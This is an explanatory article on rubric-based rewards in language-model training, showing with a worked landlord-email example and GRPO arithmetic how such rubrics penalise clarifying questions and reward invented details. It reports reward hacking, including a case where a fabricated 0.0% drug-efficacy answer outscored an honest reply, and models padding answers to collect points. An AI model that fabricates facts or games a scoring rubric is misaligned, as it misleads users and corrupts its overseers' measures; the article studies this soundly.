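# Checklist rewards and the penalty on clarifying questions in underspecified requests

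## What is a checklist reward, and when is a request underspecified?

A checklist reward is a score that developers use to train a language model on requests that have no answer key. A person or, more often now, another language model lists what a good reply to a particular request should contain. A judge model ticks off the items it finds in a reply, and training makes replies with more ticks more probable. The method spread in 2025. It suits requests that contain everything the model needs, but many requests are underspecified, meaning that they leave out something the model needs. For example, a tenant who types "Write an email telling my landlord I am moving out" has left out the date. If the model replies by asking for it, that reply does not yet contain any of the email that the checklist was meant to assess.

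### How a score changes a model

A language model fresh from reading large amounts of text can already write a passable email, along with a great many bad ones. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that shifts the odds among the replies the model could write. The model in training goes by the name of the policy. One round of training on one request runs as follows:

1. The policy writes several replies to the same request. It picks each word partly at random, so the replies differ.
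2. A scoring procedure gives each reply a number, the reward.
3. An algorithm slightly changes the policy's internal parameters, so that the replies with high rewards become more probable and the replies with low rewards less so.

Developers repeat this over thousands of requests. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled sixteen replies per request and used group relative policy optimization, which compares each reply's score with the average for replies to the same request. Even a decent reply becomes less likely if it scores below that average. Developers don't give the policy a model answer or an explanation of its scores.

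The outcome therefore depends on the second step. For mathematics, a program can compare the answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. No program can do the same for a letter, a travel plan or advice about a rash, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RubricHub* that most real requests are open-ended like these. The older solution was to have people compare pairs of replies, then train a second model to predict which reply people would prefer. Gunjal and colleagues note that such reward models need a lot of comparisons and tend to base their predictions on length, formatting and the quirks of the people who did the comparing.

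### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading replies to one particular request. Each criterion is a single item that a reply either meets or does not meet, and its weight is the number of points it is worth. The judge is the language model that decides which criteria a reply meets. For the landlord email a rubric might look like this:

- The email states the date on which the tenant will leave (weight 5).
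- The email asks how and when the landlord will return the deposit (weight 3).
- The email is polite and no longer than 150 words (weight 2).

A short, polite email that gives the date but omits the deposit earns 7 points out of 10, so its reward is 0.7. Real rubrics are longer. Those of Gunjal and colleagues have 7 to 20 items, and Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, had experts write 10 to 40 for each request. *RubricArmor* (2026) counts every criterion equally instead of using weights, so the reward is the share of criteria that the reply meets.

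Developers used written criteria to train language models before 2025. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, begin their account in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model gives feedback on replies according to a written set of principles. Rule Based Rewards followed in 2024 and used short written rules directly as a reward, mainly for safety. Constitutional AI applied the same principles to every request, but in 2025 developers began to write a new list of criteria for each one.

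Later work on checklist rewards followed two methods from that year. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, introduced Rubrics as Rewards, which turns the kind of request-specific rubric researchers had been using to test models into a reward for reinforcement learning. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, which extracts a checklist from each instruction, scores replies on every item with a judge model and small checking programs, and combines the scores into a reward.

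The results explain why others took up the idea. Gunjal and colleagues compared their method with a judge that marks each reply from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Their best version scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. HealthBench itself grades by rubric, so part of that gain may come from practice at this style of grading. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't use rubrics, the gain was 7 percent. A single generic list for all requests, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than lists written for each request. This result encourages developers to write criteria that describe the expected reply in detail. Half a year later, Li and colleagues had assembled about 110,000 questions with rubrics, and the questions in writing and medicine had more than 30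 criteria each on average.

### What makes a request underspecified

An underspecified request omits information on which the right answer depends. The landlord request omits the leaving date, and probably also the notice period in the lease and whether the tenant is leaving before a fixed term ends. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt as underspecified when it lacks an essential requirement, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. A request can be missing information, or it can contain a word with more than one possible meaning. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) lists these as separate types, and its title is itself an underspecified question because it leaves the championship and the sport unclear. The distinction matters little for rewards, because in both cases the user has information that the model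 lacks.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of their requests, using two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They selected conversations in which the researcher read an answer and then rephrased the question, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 cases the last wording contained something new. Of those 176 first attempts, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope such as a period or a population, 37 percent lacked the precise technical term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. Because the study covers only three people and excludes conversations in which the researcher was content with the first answer or gave up, its figures are a guide to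 the kinds of thing people omit but weak evidence of how often they omit them.

Whether a request is underspecified is separate from how hard it is. Searching a four-hundred-page contract for contradictions is hard, but all the material is there, so a better model will do it better. A notice to a landlord is easy to write, but if the user hasn't given the date, a better model can't fill it in any more reliably than a worse one.

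The line between a fully specified request and an underspecified one is a little blurry, because models can fill in conventions. Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each left out half of the requirements for the task. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model still met the omitted requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The figure was 70.7 percent for requirements about format and 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones presumably guess more of the conventions. They still cannot infer a date known only to the tenant, unless they can read it in a calendar or an earlier conversation.

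Not every vague request is underspecified. "How should I organize my desk?" includes almost no detail about the desk, but a dozen different suggestions could all be good. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, use it as an example of harmless variety and contrast it with "What is the capital of Georgia?", where the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. They test for logical conflict, counting a question as ambiguous if two of its valid answers cannot both hold under a single interpretation. When they applied this test to an existing collection of questions, they found that 206 that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous were not. The usual mistake is to flag a question like "Where is the Colosseum?" as ambiguous because it has several answers, even though Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct.

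The test of logical conflict works fairly well for the landlord email. A notice for 31 March and a notice for 30 June cannot both be right for the same tenant, whereas a warm version and a neutral version probably can. The test seems too narrow for other writing tasks. In an example from the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), a user wants help with a Valentine's Day card for a husband. No two cards contradict each other, so the test would not count the request as underspecified. The Model Spec nonetheless recommends asking about tone and shared memories, because a completely generic card would not get the user much further.

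An account based on value handles both cases better. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) measures a question's value by how much the user's answer improves the best available outcome, on average. If a user requests a picture of a family at breakfast, to use the paper's example, the wood of the table hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a good deal if the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue. On this view, underspecification is a matter of degree and depends on what the user wants the reply for.

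### Four ways to reply

A model can respond to an underspecified request in four main ways. The examples are all replies to "Write an email telling my landlord I am moving out".

- A clarifying question asks for the missing information before any answer: "What date are you leaving, and how much notice does your lease require?"
- A best-guess answer is complete and fills the gaps with assumptions: "Dear Mr Harris, I am giving you thirty days' notice and will leave the flat on 30 June."
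- A scoped partial answer covers only what the model can answer and names what is missing: "Here is the email with the leaving date blank; I need the date from you to finish it."
- A branching answer treats each plausible reading separately: "If you rent month to month, send the first version; if you are ending a fixed term early, send the second."

A model that answers with its best guess can state its assumption openly or make it silently. If it adds a line such as "I have assumed a notice period of thirty days", the tenant can correct it. Otherwise, the tenant has to notice that the model made up the date. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, the newest from early 2025, and found that they overwhelmingly answered outright. Most of the models recognised well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous, but none asked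 for clarification more than about 5 percent of the time when simply given the same questions.

Branching answers suit requests with a few distinct readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) prompts the model to give up to five interpretations and answer each. This works when "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state, but not when a leaving date is missing, because the date could be any day of the year.

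Other classifications group replies differently. For example, *It Depends* (2025) sorts them into answer attempts, clarifications and hedging, and counts any reply built on "if you meant" as hedging. Here the partial answer and the branching answer need separate names because they may earn credit on quite different rubric items.

None of the four is right for every request, and real replies often mix them. The Model Spec allows any combination. It tells the model to look for the missing information in the context or in sources it can search, then weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Its default leans towards answering. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York, say so, and offer to switch. Asking which Rochester the user means counts as a violation. If a user asks for the roster of the Giants,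 with no hint of the sport, the model should ask which team the user means or cover them all. Georgia and Rochester are ambiguous in the same way, since each name can refer to more than one place, so whether a model should ask depends on more than whether information is missing.

### When the grading happens

Which of these replies a policy learns to give depends on what the judge is given to read. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the criteria from the user's request, and the judge later reads the request, the reply and one criterion at a time. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses the same rubric for all replies to a given training request, so the developers don't have to write it again and every reply is held to the same standard. Mehta and colleagues train only on single-turn requests, where the exchange ends after one user message and one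 reply.

Checklist rewards are usually single-turn, so the judge grades the reply before the user can respond. When a request is underspecified, the score therefore leaves out the user's answer to a clarifying question and the better email that would have followed. Developers also write the rubric before anyone has seen the reply, so its items describe the kind of reply they expected. A multi-turn reward also counts what happens after the user responds. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) compared ordinary single-turn preference labels with "double-turn" labels, which account for what happens after the user answers the question.

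## What score does a clarifying question get from a rubric written for a full answer?

A clarifying question scores close to zero, and usually less than a letter with a made-up date. The table below shows where the points go in the landlord email example, using an invented rubric that expands the three-item one above. Eight items are worth 20 points in total, and a ninth subtracts 4 points if the reply contains invented facts.

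The user has still typed only "Write an email telling my landlord I am moving out". The first reply is a best-guess answer, a letter that gives thirty days' notice and a leaving date of 30 June, neither of which the user mentioned. The letter also asks about the deposit and proposes an inspection. The second reply is a scoped partial answer, the same letter with blanks for the date, the notice period and the new address. The third is a bare clarifying question: "Happy to help! What date are you leaving, and how much notice does your lease require?"

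| Criterion | Points | Letter with invented date | Letter with blanks | Bare question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the tenant intends to leave | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gives the move-out date | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| States the notice period | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for the return of the deposit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Proposes a final inspection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives a forwarding address | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
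| Has a polite tone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has the format of an email | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Positive points* | *20* | *18* | *11* | *1* |
| Contains invented facts | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The clarifying question earns one point, for politeness. It misses the other seven positive items because they describe something in an email. All eight positive items are presence-based criteria, which a reply meets by including something. Such criteria carry most of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

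A judge generally has no way to mark a rubric item as too early to score. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces the instructions for HealthBench's judge, which reads the whole conversation but scores only the last reply. The judge takes one item at a time and marks it true only if the reply meets every part of it, and false otherwise. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the judge has to choose between "present" and "not present", even when the reply is a refusal.

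Some judging errors would raise the question's score. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, wrongly gave credit in 10.3 percent of its decisions on medical criteria and 19.8 percent on scientific ones. One recurrent error was to accept a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. A judge that makes this error might credit "What date are you leaving?" for the move-out date item, which would raise the question from 1 point to 5. But it would probably give the letter with blanks the same credit, so the question would still score lowest.

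If the policy writes the letter with blanks and adds the question underneath, it still scores 11 points. It loses points when it asks the question and stops without writing the letter, as a person often would when the answer changes the whole letter.

### Turning points into a reward

Developers have several ways to convert these points into a reward. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out HealthBench's rule as a short program. It adds up the points of every item that the reply meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of the positive points:

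score = (positive points earned − penalties incurred) ÷ (all positive points)

The program then raises any negative result to 0. The letter with the invented date gets (18 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.70. The letter with blanks gets 11 ÷ 20, or 0.55, and the question gets 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05.

Mahmoud and colleagues use a normalised form that also gives credit for avoiding faults:

score = (positive points earned + penalties avoided) ÷ (all points, ignoring minus signs)

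The denominator is now 24, so the letter with the invented date scores 18 ÷ 24, or 0.75, the letter with blanks scores 15 ÷ 24, or 0.625, and the question scores 5 ÷ 24, or about 0.21. Gunjal and colleagues get the same effect by phrasing each pitfall positively, for example "The response avoids misinformation", so a reply earns points for avoiding it. They use fixed weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important items, 0.3 for optional items and 0.9 for pitfalls. If intention and date are essential, notice and deposit are important, and the rest are optional, the three landlord responses score 0.78, 0.64 and 0.22.

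The clarifying question's score is four times higher under the normalised form, but little of that is real improvement, because an empty reply also contains no invented facts and would get 4 ÷ 24, or 0.17. For the landlord rubric, the normalised score is (20 × HealthBench score + 4) ÷ 24, so the order of the replies and the relative distances between them don't change.

The letter with blanks would outscore the letter with the invented date if the penalty for invention exceeded 7 points, and the question would outscore it if the penalty exceeded 17. HealthBench's weights run from −10 to +10, so no single negative item could put the question ahead of the letter with the invented date here. Some training sets have no negative items, including the data of Mahmoud and colleagues, so the part of their formula that credits avoided faults had no items to score. Without the ninth item, the letter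 with the invented date would score 0.90.

A clarifying question can also lose points, because some negative criteria penalise omissions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces a HealthBench conversation in which a user has neck pain from leaning over a phone and wants to fix their posture. Two of the criteria award 9 and 6 points for advice. A third deducts 5 points from a reply that does not advise seeing a professional if symptoms such as headaches or tingling get worse. A model that replied only "How long has it hurt?" would earn nothing on the first two and lose 5 points on the third. On these three criteria alone, its score would be −5 ÷ 15, or −0.33.

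The two formulas can give different results in such cases because HealthBench's rule raises negative scores to 0. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a reply about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop. It earned 7 of 25 positive points for mentioning fluids, but lost 10 for failing to send the user for emergency help. HealthBench's rule raises the resulting −3 to 0, the same score a bare question would get. The normalised form gives the reply 7 ÷ 35, or 0.20, and the question 0. Few people would want the question to score higher here, since a bleeding patient needs help before anyone asks for more details.

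Whether a rubric penalizes clarifying questions therefore depends on its items, not on the arithmetic. HealthBench includes a group of conversations that test whether a model asks for missing details. But one criterion that Ravichandran and colleagues show, for a patient with tuberculosis whose oxygen is falling, gives 5 points to a reply that does not seek unnecessary context.

### A recorded case

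The landlord rubric is made up, so it doesn't show whether real rubrics ever rank an invented answer above an honest reply. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for tasks that could not be answered from the supplied documents. One task required a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no prevention trials and gave no such figure.

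The model-written rubric assigned 15 points for stating a percentage, 15 for not hedging and 20 for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that an absence of trials meant a probability of zero. A reply with that answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest reply explaining that the documents supported no estimate scored 36. Under the rubric's notes, the judge was also to give a refusal none of the first 30 points.

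This is close to a worst case, because the model that wrote the winning reply had read the rubric and was trying to score as highly as possible. Across 150 such tasks, Qin and colleagues found that a dishonest reply matched or beat the honest one on 8 to 26 percent of them, depending on which model had written the rubric. The rate also depends a lot on which model checks for dishonesty. For one fixed set of rubrics and replies, on tasks selected for being difficult, it ranged from 33 to 76 percent. In this case, the documents also lacked the missing fact, so asking the user would not have supplied it. Even so, as with the landlord email, the rubric has points for a definite value, and the only way to earn them is to make one up.

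### Collecting points from every reading

A branching answer can score much higher than a clarifying question. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Georgia. If the rubric writer had the country in mind, one item might read "States that the capital is Tbilisi". The item would name Atlanta if the writer had the American state in mind. A reply that gives both cities meets whichever item the rubric contains.

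The landlord email works similarly. Suppose the reply includes one version for a monthly tenancy, with thirty days' notice, and another for a tenant ending a fixed term early. If the judge accepts either version as stating the notice period, the reply gains those 3 points. With the date and address still blank, it has 14 points and no penalty, so it scores 0.70 under HealthBench's rule, the same as the letter with the invented date. If it also includes several sample dates and a lenient judge credits one of them, it reaches 18 points, or 0.90.

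The rubric deducts no points for the paragraphs that the tenant does not need. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this kind of incentive directly by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Paraphrasing an answer raised it by only about 1 point, so the gain is too large to be noise from the judge. Recommending a risky test that the patient did not need did not lower the reward, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

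This happens because the formula adds up separate items, so a reply can make up for missing an important item by satisfying easier ones. Shan and Shao describe a cruder version, in which models learn to pad their replies with filler to satisfy criteria about completeness. A branching answer is often much better than filler, and for Georgia it is probably the best reply available. But it gets the same credit whether the branches help the user choose or make the relevant version hard to find among three others. Separating these cases would require an explicit rubric item about length or relevance.

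### Stricter ways to score

One possible fix is to require every item instead of adding them up. Mehta and colleagues count a task as passed only if the reply meets every criterion, and the best model in their comparison passed 40.4 percent of tasks. All three landlord replies would fail, as would any other, because only the tenant knows the date. A reply that leaves the date out misses an item, and one that makes it up triggers the penalty. Requiring every item removes the disadvantage of asking, but only because every reply gets 0. If the rubric had no item about invented facts, a reply could pass only by inventing the date, the notice period and the address.

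Mehta and colleagues use the all-or-nothing rule to compare models and a graded reward to train them. The general form of that reward sorts criteria into three kinds:

reward = share of required items met + α × share of bonus items met − β × share of penalty items violated

Developers choose α and β. A reply gains reward for meeting bonus items but loses none for missing them, and it earns nothing for avoiding a penalty. Suppose the intention to leave, the date, the notice period and the deposit are required, the other four positive items are bonuses, and inventing details is the penalty item. The letter with the invented date then gets 1 + 0.75α − β, the letter with blanks gets 0.5 + 0.75α, and the clarifying question gets 0.25α.

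The letter with blanks scores highest if β is more than 0.5. The question scores higher than the invented letter only if β is more than 1 + 0.5α, and it never scores higher than the letter with blanks, whatever α and β are. When Mehta and colleagues trained a model on their instruction-following data, they treated every criterion as required and set both α and β to 0, so the reward was the share of criteria met. If the ninth landlord item becomes "contains no invented facts", the three replies meet 7, 6 and 2 of the 9 criteria.

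*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise between the plain sum and the all-or-nothing rule. It sorts the criteria into a few groups, and a reply earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. The landlord items might form one group for the legal notice (intention, date, notice period and no invented facts), one for the handover (deposit, inspection and address) and one for presentation. Both letters fail the first two groups and pass the third, so each gets 2 of 24 points, or 0.08. The question fails all three, the third because it isn't formatted as an email, and gets 0.

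The gap between the clarifying question's score and the invented letter's higher score has shrunk from 0.65 to 0.08. With the most common training algorithm, however, the size of the gap may make no difference.

### From score to training

Gunjal and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues and many others train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), usually on a group of 8 or 16 replies per request. To compare the replies, GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly, and in which direction, training changes the probability of that reply. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the formula:

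advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how far the group's rewards typically lie from their mean. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose seven of eight replies are letters with the same score and one is a question that scores lower. Call the gap d. The mean lies d ÷ 8 below the letters, so the question lies 7d ÷ 8 below the mean. The standard deviation works out at √7 × d ÷ 8. Dividing the one by the other gives

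advantage of the question = −(7d ÷ 8) ÷ (√7 × d ÷ 8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The gap d cancels out, so each letter gets 1 ÷ √7, or about +0.38. The question gets −2.65 whether it trails by 0.65 under HealthBench's rule or by only 0.01 under a more generous rubric.

The exact figure depends on the software and the number of replies. Some programs calculate the standard deviation with 7 in the denominator instead of 8, and the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) then gives −2.47. With 16 replies and the original definition, it would be −√15, or −3.87. Most programs also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only when the gap between scores is tiny too. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) covers the opposite case, where one reply in eight scores slightly higher than the rest and gets +2.47 however small its lead. The same paper proves that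 advantages stay the same if every reward in a group is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. The normalised form does this to the HealthBench scores of the landlord replies, so GRPO would treat the two formulas identically. The advantages would differ only if a score fell below 0 and HealthBench's rule raised it.

The cancellation is exact only when the group contains two distinct scores, but real groups are more mixed. The table below shows the advantages for three possible groups of eight under HealthBench's rule.

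| Replies in the group | Letter with invented date | Letter with blanks | Bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with invented date, 1 question | +0.38 | none in group | −2.65 |
| 5 with invented date, 2 with blanks, 1 question | +0.56 | −0.15 | −2.52 |
| 6 with invented date, 2 with blanks | +0.58 | −1.73 | none in group |

While the group contains a question, the letters with blanks score close to the average, so training barely discourages them. Once the questions are gone, the letters with blanks score lowest in the group, and training penalizes them most. A policy could therefore first stop asking questions and later stop leaving honest blanks, all under the same rubric.

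In a mixed group, giving the question more credit helps a little. If its score in the second row rose from 0.05 to 0.50, its advantage would improve from −2.52 to −1.68. It would still be the least favoured reply, and the advantage of the letters with blanks would drop from −0.15 to −1.07.

GRPO also applies one advantage to every word of a reply. The letter with the invented date lost 4 points for it, but its advantage is still positive, so training makes the whole letter more probable, including "30 June". Likewise, training makes the whole of a letter with blanks less probable, including its polite request for the deposit. *CriPO* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of rubric rewards, because combining many criteria into a single number can penalise useful behaviour in a low-scoring reply.

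### What this does to a rare behaviour

A group of letters with a single question among them is a realistic case. The models that Su and Cardie tested asked for clarification at most about 5 percent of the time. If a policy asks 5 percent of the time and writes eight replies, about a third of its groups will contain a question, and five out of six of those will contain only one. That question gets an advantage of around −2.65 if the letters score alike. The policy then asks less often, so fewer groups contain a question. When it asks 1 percent of the time, about 8 percent of groups do.

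Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up this process. Bay and Yearick show that, for rewards with two values, the division gives extra weight to requests on which nearly all replies succeed or nearly all fail. Here, "success" would mean writing a letter instead of asking. In very large groups, a request with a 95 percent success rate gets a weight of about 4.6, compared with 2 for a request with a 50 percent success rate. With groups of eight, the difference is much smaller, roughly 2.5 against 1.9 by their figures, because so many groups contain no question.

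Developers can leave out the division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. The lone question's advantage would then be −0.57 if it trailed by 0.65 and −0.04 if it trailed by 0.05, so partial credit for a question would make a real difference. Another option, which *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyses, is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of requests, so that a small gap on one request stays small relative to the large gaps on others.

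There are also reasons to prefer these variants that don't involve clarifying questions. If eight letters are equally good and the judge mistakenly denies one of them the point for politeness, ordinary GRPO gives that letter −2.65 as well. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, as rubric scores from a fallible judge are. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

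The arithmetic is also symmetrical. If a policy nearly always asked, seven of its eight replies might be questions scoring 0.05, and the one letter, with or without an invented date, would get an advantage of +2.65. GRPO reinforces the replies that the rubric ranks highest, and the landlord rubric ranks a letter above a question.

### When no sample asks

Suppose now that none of the eight replies is a question. GRPO compares only the replies in the group, so it gives no information about how a question would have scored. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified model in which each possible reply has its own adjustable preference score. Training raises or lowers the preference score of each reply in the group in proportion to its advantage. The preference score of a reply outside the group doesn't change, because any change would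 depend only on the sum of the advantages, which is always zero in GRPO.

Training therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of a question that the policy doesn't write, but that probability can still fall. Probabilities must add up to one, so if training makes already likely letters more likely, less probability is left for everything else. Real models also use the same parameters for all requests, so a change that makes the policy less likely to ask about a move-out date can make it less likely to ask about a travel budget. Yu and colleagues note that these side effects depend on how similar the replies are and don't indicate how good the missing reply would have been.

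Some developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which would slow the loss of clarifying questions along with every other change. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small penalty, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used none in its main experiments. It also reports that with a stronger penalty, the policy stayed close to the original model and learned little from the rubric.

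If all eight replies in a group get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the request contributes nothing to that round of training. The all-or-nothing rule would have this effect on the landlord request every time, so training on that request would not change whether the policy asks a clarifying question or invents dates.

A developer could add a rubric item worth 20 points for asking about the move-out date, but *CriPO* points out that a criterion which no reply in the group satisfies produces no training signal. If the policy has almost stopped asking questions, the new item will have no effect in nearly every group. The developer would first have to get some questions into the sample, for instance by training the policy on written examples of good ones. GRPO would then give a single question that outscored seven letters with equal scores an advantage of +2.65, even if its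 score was only one point higher.

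## Why do rubrics assume that the reply will be complete?

The landlord rubric gives 4 points for a move-out date, although the tenant never mentioned one. A rubric writer can add an item like that without deciding that the policy shouldn't ask for the date. Developers need some idea of a good reply to write criteria, and they usually have a finished answer in mind. They may get that idea from a reference answer, strong sample replies, the wording of the request or a reviewer's list of omissions. How the rubric handles an underspecified request depends on which of these they use.

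### Criteria from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for each question, based on the question and a reference answer. The prompt for medical questions describes the reference as "The ideal answer, including any specific facts, explanations, or advice". Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, and "if missing, the response is invalid". But the prompt ends with a note that the reference may not be exhaustive and is only for guidance.

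Suppose the reference for the landlord email is a letter with a leaving date of 30 June. The rubric writer might turn this into the criterion "states a leaving date" or the more specific "states that the tenant is leaving on 30 June". A clarifying question fails both. A letter with the tenant's real date, say 31 August, passes the first but fails the second, so the more specific criterion would penalise the policy even for a correct letter. If the reference were itself a clarifying question, the rubric writer would produce criteria for asking by the same procedure. But the models that Su and Cardie tested almost never asked, so a reference answer from a similar model would nearly always contain a guess.

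Details of a reference answer easily become requirements in a rubric. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model compare sample replies with an expert's answer and write new criteria for the flaws it found. These criteria tended to require whatever the expert had chosen to do, even though other choices could be equally correct. They left this step out of the final version of their method.

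A rubric can require too much even when the reference is short. One question in the science data of Gunjal and colleagues is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. No such word exists, and the writer probably meant "emulsifiers". The reference answer names the better solvent in a single sentence. The rubric still gives 4 of its 24 positive points for explaining how immulcifiers modify solubility, and none for asking what the word means. That item can't have come from the reference, so the model must have taken it from the question, along with the misspelling.

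Developers still have good reason to use reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy on different sets of rubrics and tested it on HealthBench questions that they had held back from training. It scored 35.9 percent with rubrics written using reference answers, 32.0 percent with rubrics written without them, and 34.8 percent with the physicians' own rubrics. These are overall scores, so they don't show how the reference answers affected clarifying questions in particular.

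### Criteria from strong replies

Li and colleagues also start from a reference reply, and ask for criteria that make other replies "match or exceed the rigor, structure, and completeness" of it. For questions that lack key details, their generation prompt calls for criteria that reward "requesting necessary clarifications or acknowledging assumptions, as modeled by the [Reference Answer]". The last phrase ties these criteria to what the reference reply does. The rubric should reward asking for the leaving date if the reference asks for it. But if the reference makes up a date, it contains no clarification to use as a model, though a rubric writer might still add the criterion unprompted.

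A second prompt, used to generate criteria that subtract points, has a stronger rule that penalises a reply if it neither asks for missing key details nor states its assumptions, whatever the reference does. This would count against a reply that invented a date in the landlord letter without saying so. However, Li and colleagues left subtracting criteria out of their main training because including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to judges being inaccurate on negative criteria.

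Their next two steps make the rubric longer and more demanding. First, they merge the criteria written by several models, combining two only if their meaning is identical. In a rubric for a patient whose foot turns red after ankle surgery, two criteria each give 10 points for much the same explanation of how gravity affects blood flow, so a reply that first asks about swelling misses both.

Then they pick two replies that scored highly on the merged rubric, and a model writes stricter criteria based on what distinguishes an exceptional reply from an excellent one. A clarifying question that did badly on the merged rubric won't be one of the two, so the stricter criteria describe complete answers even more closely.

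In one of their published samples, for example, a user wants a course description rewritten and refers to "the text I will paste after this message". The message already contains one filled-in module, so a model could reasonably either work on that or ask whether more text is coming. None of the 24 criteria gives credit for asking. One requires exactly seven activities and another exactly five outcomes, though the user asked only for "a list" of each. The numbers presumably come from one of the strong replies.

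Human experts can work in a similar way. For the dataset of Mehta and colleagues, an expert drafted each request and a reference response. The rubric came from "rubric authoring against the reference", followed by a second expert's review. To check the judge, the rubric author graded a reference response by hand, compared the result with the judge's verdicts, then edited the response so that the correct verdict changed. This is a good way to find ambiguous criteria, but it doesn't test how the rubric treats a reply that asks a question unless the author happens to try one.

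### Checklists from the wording of the request

Viswanathan and colleagues extract their checklists from the instruction itself, so no reference answer can add its own details. One step of Rubricon works the same way. There, a model is prompted to list the "atomic, objective requirements that any valid response must satisfy" and justify each one with a short quotation from the request. It must leave out anything implicit, including common-sense expectations.

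When this is applied strictly to "Write an email telling my landlord I am moving out", it yields two requirements: the reply is an email, and it says that the tenant is moving out. Neither mentions a date, so the letter with the invented date and the letter with blanks both get full marks, and the policy gains nothing by inventing a date. The clarifying question still gets zero because it isn't an email.

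Extraction therefore removes the reward for inventing facts but keeps the penalty for asking, because the phrase "any valid response" doesn't allow for a valid reply that postpones the task. A very short checklist also can't distinguish a careful notice from a careless one, so developers tend to combine extraction with other sources of criteria.

### Criteria from omissions

Rubricon, which Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI published in October 2026, goes furthest in looking for what a rubric has missed. It starts with five draft rubrics that follow a guide that includes the advice "Include everything you would want in a perfect response".

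To choose among the drafts, the method compares sample replies from a strong model and a weak one. A criterion's edge is the share of the strong model's replies that pass it minus the share of the weak model's replies that pass it. The method picks the draft with the highest average edge. This puts a criterion that rewards asking a clarifying question at a slight disadvantage. If neither model's samples contain a question, the criterion's edge is zero. Adding it to a draft of 20 criteria with an average edge of 0.30 would lower the average to about 0.29, and the method could then pick another draft.

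The method then searches for gaps in the chosen rubric, partly through a procedure called completeness probing:

1. A model writes a reply that satisfies every criterion in the current rubric.
2. A reviewer, also a language model, sees the request and the reply but not the rubric. It lists what a careful expert would have included and the reply does not.
3. Another call to the model turns the relevant omissions into new criteria.

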